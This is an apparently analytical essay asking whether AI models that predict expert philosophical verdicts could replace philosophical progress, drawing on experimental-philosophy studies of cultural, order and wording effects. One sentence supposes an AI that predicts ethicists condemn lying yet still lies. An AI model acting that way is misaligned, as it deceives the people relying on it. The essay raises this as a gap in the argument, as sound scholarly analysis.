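# Can AI models that predict expert philosophical judgments replace philosophical progress?

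## The proposal and the argument for it

Professional philosophers make judgments, or verdicts, about cases and questions, for example that a person doesn't know something or that an act is wrong. A verdict predictor is an AI model that forecasts the verdicts a given group of people would give. Philosophy moves slowly, and an AI in unfamiliar situations may need answers before philosophers have agreed on any. One suggestion is to use forecasts in place of the missing answers and train the AI's values on them.

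Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its servers. One server holds a new kind of digital mind, a program that learns, remembers past conversations and asks its operators to leave it running. The company wants to delete the program to free up space. No law covers the deletion, and no accepted theory of consciousness settles whether the program can suffer. A verdict predictor forecasts that 70% of ethicists would call deletion wrong.

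If the predictor is good, a poll of ethicists would come out close to that number, but the majority could still be mistaken about deletion, since the other 30% may have the better argument. Nor is 70% the probability that deletion is wrong. Ethicists read the same books, and if most of them rely on the same false theory of consciousness, they will be wrong together. The AI also still needs a rule for how to act when ethicists disagree. A 70% majority might be ample reason to hold off if the company can wait a month, but a poor reason if the program is crowding out a hospital's records.

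### How philosophers reach verdicts

Much of philosophy relies on the method of cases, which tests a theory against judgments about real or imagined situations. According to one theory, for example, knowledge is justified true belief. In a case used to test it, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, yet many philosophers judge that she does not know the time. They count cases with this structure, called Gettier cases after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, against the theory. Their judgment is an intuition, meaning that it seems right when they consider the case, before any explicit argument for it.

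Philosophers disagree about what intuitions are evidence of. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) explain in *Experimental Philosophy* that, from intuitions about knowledge, some philosophers would draw conclusions only about the word "knowledge" or the concept behind it, while others draw conclusions about knowledge itself. This matters for a verdict predictor because what people say about a case is good evidence of how they use a word, but much less obviously evidence of whether a digital mind has a claim to go on existing.

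Philosophers rarely accept or reject a theory because of a single intuition. Someone who believes that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure may consider a case in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five people. Her theory implies that she should push him, but her intuition is that pushing him is wrong. She can amend the theory, give up the intuition, or look for a better principle. She reaches reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her principles and her judgments about cases to fit each other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, adds that the simplicity of the principles also counts, and that two philosophers may endorse different equilibria. So an ethicist who answers "wrong" on a survey may be giving a first reaction or a judgment she reached after twenty years of adjustment, and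 we can't tell which from her answer.

### Why AI designers want philosophical answers

An alignment target is whatever designers want an AI's values or behaviour to match. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. An AI aligned with instructions would delete the digital mind on the company's server when the company told it to, but one aligned with values would need some view on whether deletion is wrong.

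Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it would be dangerous for designers to avoid philosophy by aligning AI with people's present preferences. Given humanity's moral track record, they write, doing so "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". The more an AI decides, the more philosophy it seems to need. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued this in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) for the extreme case of an AI powerful enough to settle the future of the universe. Such an AI must know which outcomes are valuable, a question in moral philosophy whose answer depends on the philosophy of mind and metaphysics. It also needs the right decision theory and epistemology to avoid making the same mistakes forever. Less powerful systems need less philosophy, and Carlsmith thinks much of the discussion overstates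 how much ordinary AI safety requires. But even a far less powerful AI, the one on the company's server, already faces a hard question.

The question is also new. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it later meets. A model trained on verdicts about people and animals may have learned nothing that helps with a mind that its operators can copy, pause for a year and restart. Dai suggested in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that philosophy is partly how humans cope with such shifts, since people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and start to reason instead of answering from habit. A case like this is new both to a verdict predictor and to the ethicists whose verdicts it forecasts, who may not have reached settled verdicts yet.

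### Why prediction appeals

Prediction is attractive because researchers can score it. Let *p* be the share of ethicists who call an act wrong in a survey and *q* the share that the model forecasts. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, (*q* − *p*)². If the forecast is 0.70 and the survey result is 0.68, the error is 0.0004. Researchers can average this error over a few hundred questions to compare two models, and engineers can train a model to reduce it. But the formula doesn't measure whether the act is in fact wrong, so the error on the digital mind would be 0.0004 whether deleting it were murder or morally trivial.

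Nobody has a comparable score for philosophical truth. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, calls the general unverifiability of philosophical answers the biggest part of the challenge of getting AI to do philosophy well. Carlsmith contrasts ethics with forecasting, where the events eventually happen and show who was right. Ethics never gets that feedback. One can record where philosophers come to agree, but whether they have agreed on the right thing is a further question. A verdict predictor therefore swaps a question that nobody can mark for a neighbouring one that anybody with a survey budget can. Whether the swap is legitimate depends on an argument, which in its barest form has four premises:

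1. Expert verdicts are stable enough, and widely enough shared, to be a definite thing to predict.
2. Models can predict those verdicts, in new cases as well as familiar ones.
3. The predicted verdicts are correct, or are the best guide available.
4. Correct verdicts are what philosophical progress would have supplied.

Therefore an AI trained on the predictions has sound values.

Experiments and surveys can test premises 1 and 2. If an ethicist's verdict on deletion changes with the order of the questions, the model has no fixed verdict to predict. If the model predicts verdicts well for trolley cases but poorly for digital minds, it fails on the questions where designers most want help.

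Premise 3 links what philosophers believe to what is true, and there are two ways to defend it. The first is that philosophers, like doctors, have training that makes them more likely to be right. But medicine can check its experts by counting how many patients recover, and philosophy has no comparable test. The second is that moral truths are facts about what people would judge or value under suitable conditions, so a perfect forecast of those judgments would be a forecast of the truth. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this would make moral truth easier for an AI to reach. But they point out that the account is not at all plausible for questions such as whether God exists, and that whether moral truth depends on attitudes in this way is itself a philosophical question whose answer no one can verify.

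The "or" in premise 3 also creates a gap in the argument, because premise 4 is about correct verdicts and the best available guide can still be a poor one. Defending only the weaker half of premise 3 supports a weaker conclusion, roughly that the AI's values are as good as anyone can make them for now. That might be enough for a decision about server space, but it is a much weaker basis for a decision that nobody can reverse.

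Premise 4 is open to dispute because, on some accounts, progress consists in understanding, which a list of right answers does not provide. The step to the conclusion also assumes that training works as intended, but an AI might predict perfectly that ethicists condemn lying and still lie.

### Which verdicts to predict

"What ethicists would say" is ambiguous, and the argument changes with each reading. On the plainest reading, it means what ethicists would answer if asked today. Researchers can survey ethicists and score the model against their answers within weeks.

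A more demanding target is the verdict ethicists would give under good conditions. They would have a full technical account of how the digital mind works, two weeks to think, and the best arguments on each side, and they would not see their colleagues' answers. This is one kind of idealised verdict, which is what someone would conclude with more information, time and reflection. A research team could still score the forecast to some extent by paying thirty ethicists to go through this exercise and comparing their answers with the forecast. But the team would have to decide what counts as good conditions, which is partly a philosophical question.

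The most ambitious target for prediction is the verdict philosophers would reach after long reflection. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai describes one route to a good future in which technological progress pauses while people, perhaps with help from AIs, spend thousands or millions of years on philosophical problems. No one can collect data from the end of such a period. Dai also compares philosophy to a type of computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its own output. It solves a problem if the edits eventually stop and the remaining output is right, but an observer never knows whether the current output is final. On this comparison, a survey of philosophers' present verdicts records the output while it is still being edited.

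The proposal is attractive because its predictions can be checked and because the predicted verdicts are likely to be right, but it is thus hard to have both advantages at once. Predictions of present verdicts are easy to score, but those verdicts give the least reason to believe premise 3, because past experts agreed on plenty that their successors rejected. Verdicts after long reflection have the best claim to be right, but checking a forecast of them is no easier than answering the original philosophical question. An advocate who cites a model's accuracy on surveys of present opinion and then relies on the authority of long reflection has switched from one kind of verdict to the other.

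### Black boxes and white boxes

Dai's 2013 post places this proposal among other options. Designers could solve every philosophical problem in advance and write the answers into the AI, but they would have to foresee every problem it will ever face. If they cannot, the AI must do some philosophy after it is built, and Dai distinguishes two ways to arrange that. A "black-box" AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve its philosophical problems, without its builders understanding how those minds work. A "white-box" AI uses an algorithm for doing philosophy, specified by builders who understand philosophy well enough to write one.

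A verdict predictor is a black box, and Dai had two worries about black boxes. Builders will struggle to test and debug a process they do not understand, and the designs then under discussion required an AI to gain superhuman power before it could answer any philosophical question, so nobody could safely try them out first. The second worry does not apply to the predictor, because researchers can run one now on harmless questions and look at the results. The first worry is more serious for the predictor than for the black boxes Dai had in mind. A reader replied to Dai that a box made of people could be tested the way people usually are, which had some force because one can cross-examine a philosopher, real or simulated. The predictor has no philosopher inside it to cross-examine, only a statistical copy of what philosophers have said.

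Dai's later post describes more exactly what such a copy leaves out, dividing philosophical reasoning into proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating a hidden state that changes how a person does both. Machine learning might be able to reproduce the evaluation, but Dai doubted that it could capture the rest, because examples of people producing new philosophical ideas are scarce and the hidden state leaves no record to train on. In the case of the digital mind, a predictor might therefore forecast how ethicists respond to the arguments of 2026 but miss an argument no one has thought of yet that would change their minds.

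By contrast, nobody knows how to start on the white-box route. In a comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), Dai observed that mathematics has logic and set theory as imperfect formalisations, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for predicting data that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Philosophy has nothing remotely like them. The post sets out the contrary view of the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson that philosophy is a science, with no fundamentally different method from the others. If Williamson is right, AIs able to automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, and the missing formalisation is less of an obstacle. Attempts to supply one include AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*. None has succeeded, so copying philosophers' outputs remains tempting, mainly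 because it is feasible.

### Who defends the proposal

Few people defend the four-premise argument as it stands. The closest published argument comes from machine ethics. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) argued that explicit principles, settled by a consensus of ethicists, should guide the behaviour of autonomous systems. Their program takes ethicists' verdicts on particular dilemmas and infers a general principle that fits them. They tested the principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's answers with those of ethicists. In one run, the ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions (about 88%). The Andersons make premise 1 easier to defend by limiting its scope. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, they expect a consensus to emerge in many of the areas where people are likely to use such machines. The AI with the digital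 mind on its server is already outside those areas, though a robot that helps in a care home might stay within them.

A commenter in the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* made a similar proposal, which was to build better and better models of philosophy and check them against each other and against human reasoning they had not seen in training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, that would be grounds for confidence. They would only need to find each other's answers acceptable and not disastrous, rather than reach the same verdicts. Dai replied that whole classes of philosophical problem could go untested because no one had yet realised that they exist. This is distribution shift again, and a high score on the questions people thought to ask is no evidence against it.

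Other proposals rely on philosophers' assessments of reasoning instead of their verdicts. Bentham's Bulldog would have philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions, and then have the best of those AIs grade the next generation. *MoReBench* (2025) already does something similar on a small scale, using criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy to grade how models reason through dilemmas. These proposals don't need premise 3 in its original form, but they do need philosophers' assessments to be reasonably consistent, because grades that depend on the order in which essays are read are as poor a training signal as verdicts that depend on the order of the cases.

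## How much philosophical intuitions vary with wording, order and background

The argument's first premise depends on expert verdicts being fairly stable and widely shared. Most of the evidence comes from experimental philosophy, which studies philosophical judgments through surveys and experiments, and most participants have no training in philosophy. These participants' answers are relevant to the premise to the extent that experts react as other people do, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that experts do so on some moral dilemmas.

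Verdicts on a case can vary with who answers, how researchers present the case, and the respondent's mood or state. The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2021) similarly distinguishes studies that compare groups from studies that change the situation in which people answer. If verdicts differ by culture or wording, a verdict predictor can forecast the answer for each one, but its designers must then choose which culture to follow or which wording to use. Moods are harder because the model has no information about a respondent's mood and can't adjust for it.

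### Culture, class and gender

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich began the debate with *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They gave undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey short stories and asked whether the character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. In one story, a Gettier case, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of 66 Western students, 49 (74%) gave the standard philosophical answer that Bob only believes it. But 13 of 23 East Asian students (57%) said that he knows it, and so did 14 of 23 students with roots in the Indian subcontinent (61%).

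The East Asian result fits earlier findings in psychology that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge, but its causes are odd. The researchers also surveyed adults they approached near shops and found differences between social classes. In one story, Jim believes on good evidence that nicotine without smoking does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence but didn't. Among people who had never attended college, 12 of 24 (50%) said that Jim knows this, compared with 6 of 35 (17%) among those who had.

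The groups did agree on one case. Almost nobody in any group said that a man who has a "special feeling" about a coin toss, and happens to be right, knows how the coin will land.

The samples were so small that if two of the 23 East Asian students had answered the Buick question the other way, the East Asian majority would have agreed with the Western one. Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the experiment and found no evidence of a cultural difference, and FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the original as having failed to replicate. Attempts to confirm the other differences also failed, except for one involving a story in which a visitor to a zoo correctly identifies a zebra but could not have told it from a cleverly painted mule. A later team again found that Indians and Americans differ over whether he knows it is a zebra. Buckwalter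 and Stich reported several gender differences in 2011, but Seyedsayamdost (2015) retested three types of question and could not reproduce them. In The Brains Blog's *Experimental Philosophy Meets Developmental Psychology*, Knobe concludes that philosophers should stop discussing the demographic effects they used to believe in and instead discuss those the latest evidence supports.

That evidence mostly suggests agreement on Gettier cases. Surveys have found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States deny knowledge in at least some of these cases. Another team found the same three surprising patterns in how people attribute knowledge across three East Asian cultures, and something similar in the United States.

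A cultural difference in intuitions about reference has held up better. Philosophers disagree about what makes a name refer to a particular person. On the descriptivist view, a name refers to whoever best fits the description speakers associate with it. On the causal-historical view, made famous by the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to the person it was first given to, and later speakers are connected to that naming by a chain in which each learned the name from another. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) adapted one of Kripke's stories to test the two views. In the story, John has heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem. But a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who took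 the credit?

Each participant answered two questions of this kind and scored a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The 31 Western students at Rutgers averaged 1.13 points out of 2 (about 56% of answers), and the 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong averaged 0.63 (about 32%). On two other stories, in which nobody fits the description attached to a name, the groups averaged 1.23 and 1.32, not a significant difference.

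A commenter under Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* links to two papers that reproduce the Gödel result, but its meaning is still disputed. Sytsma and Livengood (2011) showed that the question is ambiguous, because "the person who really discovered" the theorem can be read from John's point of view or the narrator's, and that this affected the Westerners' answers. Even at face value, the gap between the groups is about 25 points, and the American students were split 56 to 44. A predictor given a student's nationality would therefore do little better than chance on an American. Almost all philosophers, by contrast, shared Kripke's intuition, including most of his opponents.

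### The order of cases

An irrelevant factor is something that changes a verdict without bearing on its truth. The order in which someone reads two unrelated stories seems to be a clear example. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested whether order affects verdicts about the Truetemp case, a story by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, but he doesn't know this has happened. He correctly comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room. The case tests reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. If Charles doesn't know the temperature, reliabilism is false.

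About 220 students rated their agreement that Charles knows, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.8 among those who read his story first, 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemist who clearly knows something, and 3.2 among those who had just read about the man with the special feeling about a coin. Changing the preceding story therefore moved the average from mild disagreement to mild agreement. The researchers concluded that philosophers who rely on such intuitions "can no longer rest comfortably in their armchairs".

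Most attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. Adrian Ziółkowski tried three times in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) and failed each time. Another team then ran three much larger experiments. In the first, with 1,626 participants, the averages were 3.61 when people read only about Charles, 3.47 after the chemist and 3.53 after the coin. The second, with 740 participants, used the same story but asked for a yes or a no. This time order did matter. Only 39% said that Charles knows when they read his story alone, but 57% did after the coin story, so the majority answer changed from no to yes. The third, with 555 participants, used a story closer to Lehrer's original, in which a surgeon implants a thermometer in Charles's head. The share who said that Charles knows was 61% alone, 65% after a clear case of knowledge and 68% after the coin. These differences were not significant.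 The team suspects that the one positive result was a fluke.

Answers also differed between the three experiments, which matters to anyone building a predictor. When people read the story of the rock and rated their agreement, they leaned towards saying that Charles knows, but when others read the same words and had to answer yes or no, most denied it. The share who said he knows was 39% with the rock and 61% with the surgeon, a bigger difference than the order effect that the experiments were designed to detect. The comparison is rough, since no one assigned participants at random between experiments, and a reliabilist could say that a device built to be accurate deserves more credit than a lucky blow to the head. Still, these data don't support a single answer to whether ordinary people think Charles knows, even though order mostly made no difference.

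Order has a larger and more reliable effect on judgments about moral dilemmas. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, gave participants five versions of the trolley problem, in which a man called Karl can save several people by an act that kills one. When the versions ran from the most to the least acceptable, 32% said that Karl shouldn't divert the trolley onto a side track. In the opposite order, 68% said so. Only 25 people read each order, so the true gap could be much smaller. The shares who said that Karl shouldn't push a man in front of the trolley were 76% and 80%, which is not a significant difference.

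A predictor that ignores order would do badly on the side track case. Its best single forecast, 50%, would be off by 18 points in either order. That gives a squared error of 0.0324, about eighty times the error of a model that forecasts 70% when the survey finds 68%. A predictor that accounts for order could forecast both numbers accurately, but its designers would still have no verdict on diverting the trolley.

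Some order effects may improve judgments rather than distort them. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, describes evidence that one dilemma can draw attention to part of the causal structure of the next. Someone who has just considered pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting a trolley also kills somebody. If so, the verdict on the trolley case is better informed when it comes second, and averaging verdicts across the two orders would lose that improvement.

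### The wording of a dilemma

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants dilemmas in which somebody dies whatever they choose. Half read options worded in terms of killing and half read options worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their choices. For example, people were more willing to divert a trolley when diverting it was described as saving the five people on the main track than when it was described as killing the one on the side track. In a second study, the order of the dilemmas affected answers in a series built around a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that such effects are not always large and do not always appear.

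The best-known example of a wording effect comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. The first is certain to save 200 of them, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Among participants told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die.

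In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the average answers under two wordings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). In experiments that showed each wording to different people, *d* was 0.50. But journals prefer striking results, and small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. After a statistical correction for this, *d* fell to 0.22. The effect was somewhat larger for the original disease problem (0.55) than for other scenarios (0.46).

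Sometimes a change in wording changes the question. Participants in *Wording effects in moral judgments* assessed 15 stories and were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". That isn't obviously a mistake, since one can do something wrong without deserving blame. But a model trained on judgments of blame will be off when it predicts judgments of wrongness. Sytsma and colleagues describe experiments on free will in which people who read about a particular person's act tended to say that someone in a fully determined universe can be morally responsible. When the question was abstract, people tended to say the opposite. This case is harder because philosophers can argue over which answer expresses what people really think, and survey results will depend on the wording used.

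Which of two acts people judge to be worse can depend on whether they consider the acts separately or side by side. In the six studies in *Moral preference reversals* (719 participants in total), people who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when people considered the two acts side by side.

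### The state of the person answering

A third group of experiments kept the case the same but changed the state of the person judging it. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) gave people a hypnotic suggestion to feel disgust at an ordinary word, and found that they judged acts more harshly when the description contained that word. Other researchers used bad smells and cleaning products. If such effects were common and large, nobody could reliably forecast an individual's verdict, because influences like the smell of the room usually go unrecorded.

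Disgust seems to affect moral judgments less than many moral psychologists claim, according to a 2015 review by Landy and Goodwin that McDonald and colleagues cite. The Experimental Philosophy Blog notes that many psychologists once saw both framing and priming, in which an incidental cue supposedly changes a later judgment, as evidence that subtle factors easily sway people's judgments. Priming research then suffered a series of major replication failures, while framing effects held up. The way a case is described does change how people judge it, while an incidental cue such as a passing smell mostly doesn't. This helps prediction, because a model can read the description too. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested a separate question, whether people give the same answer again days later.

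Florian Cova and colleagues (2018) tested the field's reliability by repeating 40 of its studies. About three quarters of the findings replicated, compared with fewer than half in a similar project of 100 psychology studies. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe (2020) uses one of the project's failed replications as evidence that intuitions are more stable than philosophers had thought. But the overall success rate is not evidence for or against stability. An experiment may show that people judge differently when an agent's intentions change, and that effect can replicate because people are responding consistently to something that matters.

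### From shifted ratings to flipped verdicts

An effect on average ratings does not tell us how many verdicts change. Suppose that people's inclination to call an act wrong follows a bell curve, that they say "wrong" when the inclination passes a fixed point, and that a new wording lowers everyone's inclination by *d* standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share who say "wrong" falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*). The two estimates from McDonald and colleagues then have these consequences:

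| Share saying "wrong" at first | After a shift of 0.22 | After a shift of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 31% |
| 55% | 46% | 35% |
| 70% | 62% | 51% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |

So a shift that overturns a narrow majority can leave a large one in place. If ethicists responded to wording as the participants in these experiments did, a 70% majority of them against deleting a digital mind would hold easily under the smaller shift but only barely under the larger one.

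Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated how often people's moral judgments stay the same when the framing changes. She was responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to count as justified without independent support. She compares the shares of participants who give a verdict under two presentations. In one experiment, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in a car he is selling her, and participants read one version in which they are strangers and another in which they are friends. When the strangers version came first, 88% judged the lie worse between friends, compared with 66% when the friends version came first. From this difference she infers a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's judgment, and a 78% chance that the judgment would have been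 the same either way. Across the studies she reviewed, the average chance that a judgment would have stayed the same was about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance that framing determined the judgment, well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is too high for justification.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, rightly object that a difference between two groups is not the chance that a person would change their mind. If *a* and *b* are the shares giving a particular verdict under the two presentations, at least |*a* − *b*| of people would change their verdict between them. But switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the true share can be as high as min(*a*, 1 − *b*) + min(*b*, 1 − *a*). The range is 22% to 46% for Nick's lie, and 36% to 100% for the trolley on the side track, where the shares are 32% and 68%.

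Demaree-Cotton's figure is correct only if nobody switches against the trend. That is often plausible, since few people would be more willing to divert a trolley because the description mentions killing, but comparing separate groups can't confirm it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this point in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and instead show both versions to the same people, though participants who notice the repetition may answer consistently on purpose. McDonald and colleagues found this design in only 19 of the 109 articles they reviewed.

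Other considerations support Demaree-Cotton. She left out comparisons with no significant effect, and including them would have raised her average. The studies also mostly use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. Research outside ethics suggests that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes, so everyday judgments about cruelty or theft may be much steadier. But she also worries that real situations may combine several frames at once. If three frames acted independently and each left 80% of judgments unchanged, only 51% would stay the same under all three (0.8³). When she wrote, she knew of no experiments on how frames combine.

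For a model that predicts majority verdicts, a change in one person's answer matters less than a change in the majority's. In either order, most people thought Nick's lie was worse between friends, so it is reasonable to forecast that verdict even if up to 46% of individuals would have answered differently. Forecasting a verdict on the side-track case is less reasonable because no majority view held in both orders.

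### Knobe against Stich and Machery

The disagreement over how much intuitions vary between groups is partly about what to count. Knobe observes in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* that when experimenters find an effect in one population, they usually find it in others too. He accepts that some differences exist but finds the overall degree of agreement extraordinary, since wide variation between cultures had seemed plausible before the experiments.

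In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023), Stich and Machery call this a "radically misleading portrait" of the research. In an exchange at Daily Nous, *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they complain that Knobe picked a selective sample of studies. Their own catalogue contains 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences, according to figures quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes. Knobe objected that many of these studies concern personality or style of thinking, which are not demographic differences in the usual sense. He also replied, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, that the studies on their list show the same core pattern across groups, alongside statistically significant differences.

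Both descriptions can be true of the same data. In a hypothetical survey, people in two countries rate how wrong two acts are on a scale from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 counts as wrong. In the first country, pushing a man in front of a trolley averages 6 and diverting the trolley averages 4.5. In the second, the averages are 5 and 3.5. Knobe would point out that both countries rate pushing as worse, by the same margin. Stich and Machery would point out that the second country is more lenient about both acts. Neither description includes what a predictor must capture, that both countries judge pushing wrong but only the first judges diverting wrong.

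A catalogue of 90 significant differences could contain many reversed majorities or very few. The studies average about 830 participants each (75,000 people over 90 studies). With two equal groups, a study of that size will detect a difference in average ratings of about 0.14 standard deviations, which is enough to move an evenly split verdict by five or six percentage points and a lopsided one by less. Knobe's recurring patterns do not rule out different verdicts, because two groups can rank every act in the same order and still draw the line between right and wrong in different places.

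In 2001, Weinberg and colleagues found that 32% of Western students and 12% of East Asian students said Charles knows the temperature. Most people in every group denied that he knows, but they argued that the gap still mattered because the groups seemed to be responding to different features of the stories. The gap was no longer significant in a version where scientists sent by the elders of the community rewired the man's brain. If that explanation were right, groups that agree on existing cases might disagree on new ones, which would be a problem for a model that has to forecast those verdicts. Failed replications have removed much of the evidence for the explanation, but groups that reach the same verdict for different reasons could still disagree on later cases.

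Knobe's objection about personality is also less useful to a designer than to a philosopher. If cautious and impulsive people judge differently, a forecast still depends on how many of each are in the panel, even though the objection may be a good reason not to speak of cultural relativity.

### What this means for the first premise

Replication studies have mostly not supported the worry that different cultures have incompatible ideas of knowledge, or the worry that moods and smells control what people think. Nearly everyone gives the same answer about clear cases, such as the lucky guess about a coin. For verdicts like these, the first premise is well supported, at least among lay people.

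Moral dilemmas where opinion is already divided are a harder case, because a modest change in wording or order can reverse the majority. One explanation is that people have a settled judgment which the wording distorts, much as another person standing in a scene can change how far away an object looks but not its actual distance. If so, averaging over many wordings might recover the underlying judgment. Kahneman suggested a more troubling explanation, quoted in *Framing Effects*, that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, there is no underlying judgment to recover, and the average reflects only the mix of wordings the researchers chose. The lecture notes conclude that the evidence does not yet show which explanation is right.

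Intuitions about the digital mind on the company's server are probably unstable, because framing effects seem to shrink when attitudes are strong, and few people have strong attitudes about deleting such a program. The company would say that it is freeing up disk space, and the program's defenders would say that it is ending a life. A designer could check whether the choice of words matters by using a predictor to forecast answers to a thousand descriptions of the same deletion, in different orders and with different response formats, far more cheaply than anyone could run the surveys. There is a verdict to predict if the majority holds throughout, but if it flips between "delete" and "kill", the 70% forecast depends on the wording, and the person writing the question largely determines the answer.

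## Whether philosophers' judgments are steadier than other people's

A defender of the first premise can reply that the experiments on wording and order mostly tested people who aren't professional philosophers, whereas a verdict predictor would forecast the answers of professionals, who may have learned not to let wording or order affect their judgments. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence.

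The defence usually compares philosophers with experts in other fields. Nobody would lose faith in mathematics because undergraduates' guesses about a theorem changed with a lecturer's phrasing. Mathematicians spend years learning which proofs will work, physicists learn which effects they can neglect, and lawyers learn which details of a contract matter. Philosophers spend years on thought experiments, so on this view their verdicts should be better than a student's. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this argument makes two empirical claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' intuitions less.

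The analogy requires more than years of practice, because mathematicians, physicists and lawyers, like doctors, also find out when they are wrong. A mathematician with a bad hunch gets stuck in the proof, and a lawyer with a bad argument loses the case. Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues argued in 2010 that philosophers rarely get such feedback. A student who thinks that the woman with the stopped clock does know the time will learn only that the teachers disagree. The student may come to share their verdict, which would make her easier to predict, but she would do so just as readily if they were mistaken.

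Philosophers score better than similarly educated people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. It isn't clear whether philosophy teaches people to catch such mistakes or attracts people who already do, or whether the habit helps with trolley problems, where you can't find a mistake by checking the arithmetic. Horvath and Wiegmann (2016) argue in *Intuitive expertise and intuitions about knowledge* that it is better to assess the expertise defence by testing philosophers directly than by reasoning from how expertise develops in other fields.

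### How an order effect reaches a principle

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia. Two of the dilemmas, Push and Switch, were the pushing and side-track versions of the trolley problem.

Suppose an ethicist reads Push first and rates the act as bad on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. When she then reads Switch, she is likely to rate flipping the switch similarly, because she has just condemned killing one person to save five. A colleague who reads Switch first finds it acceptable. When he then reads Push, he still rates pushing as bad, so he treats the two acts differently. The order changes opinions of Switch a good deal but barely affects opinions of Push.

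The table gives the share of people in each group who rated the two acts the same. The last row covers the 91 philosophers who had a PhD and either specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it.

| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
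| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance, and they are no evidence that training helps. Order effects were also about the same size in philosophers and other people for two further kinds of dilemma. One concerned moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. The other compared actions with omissions, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

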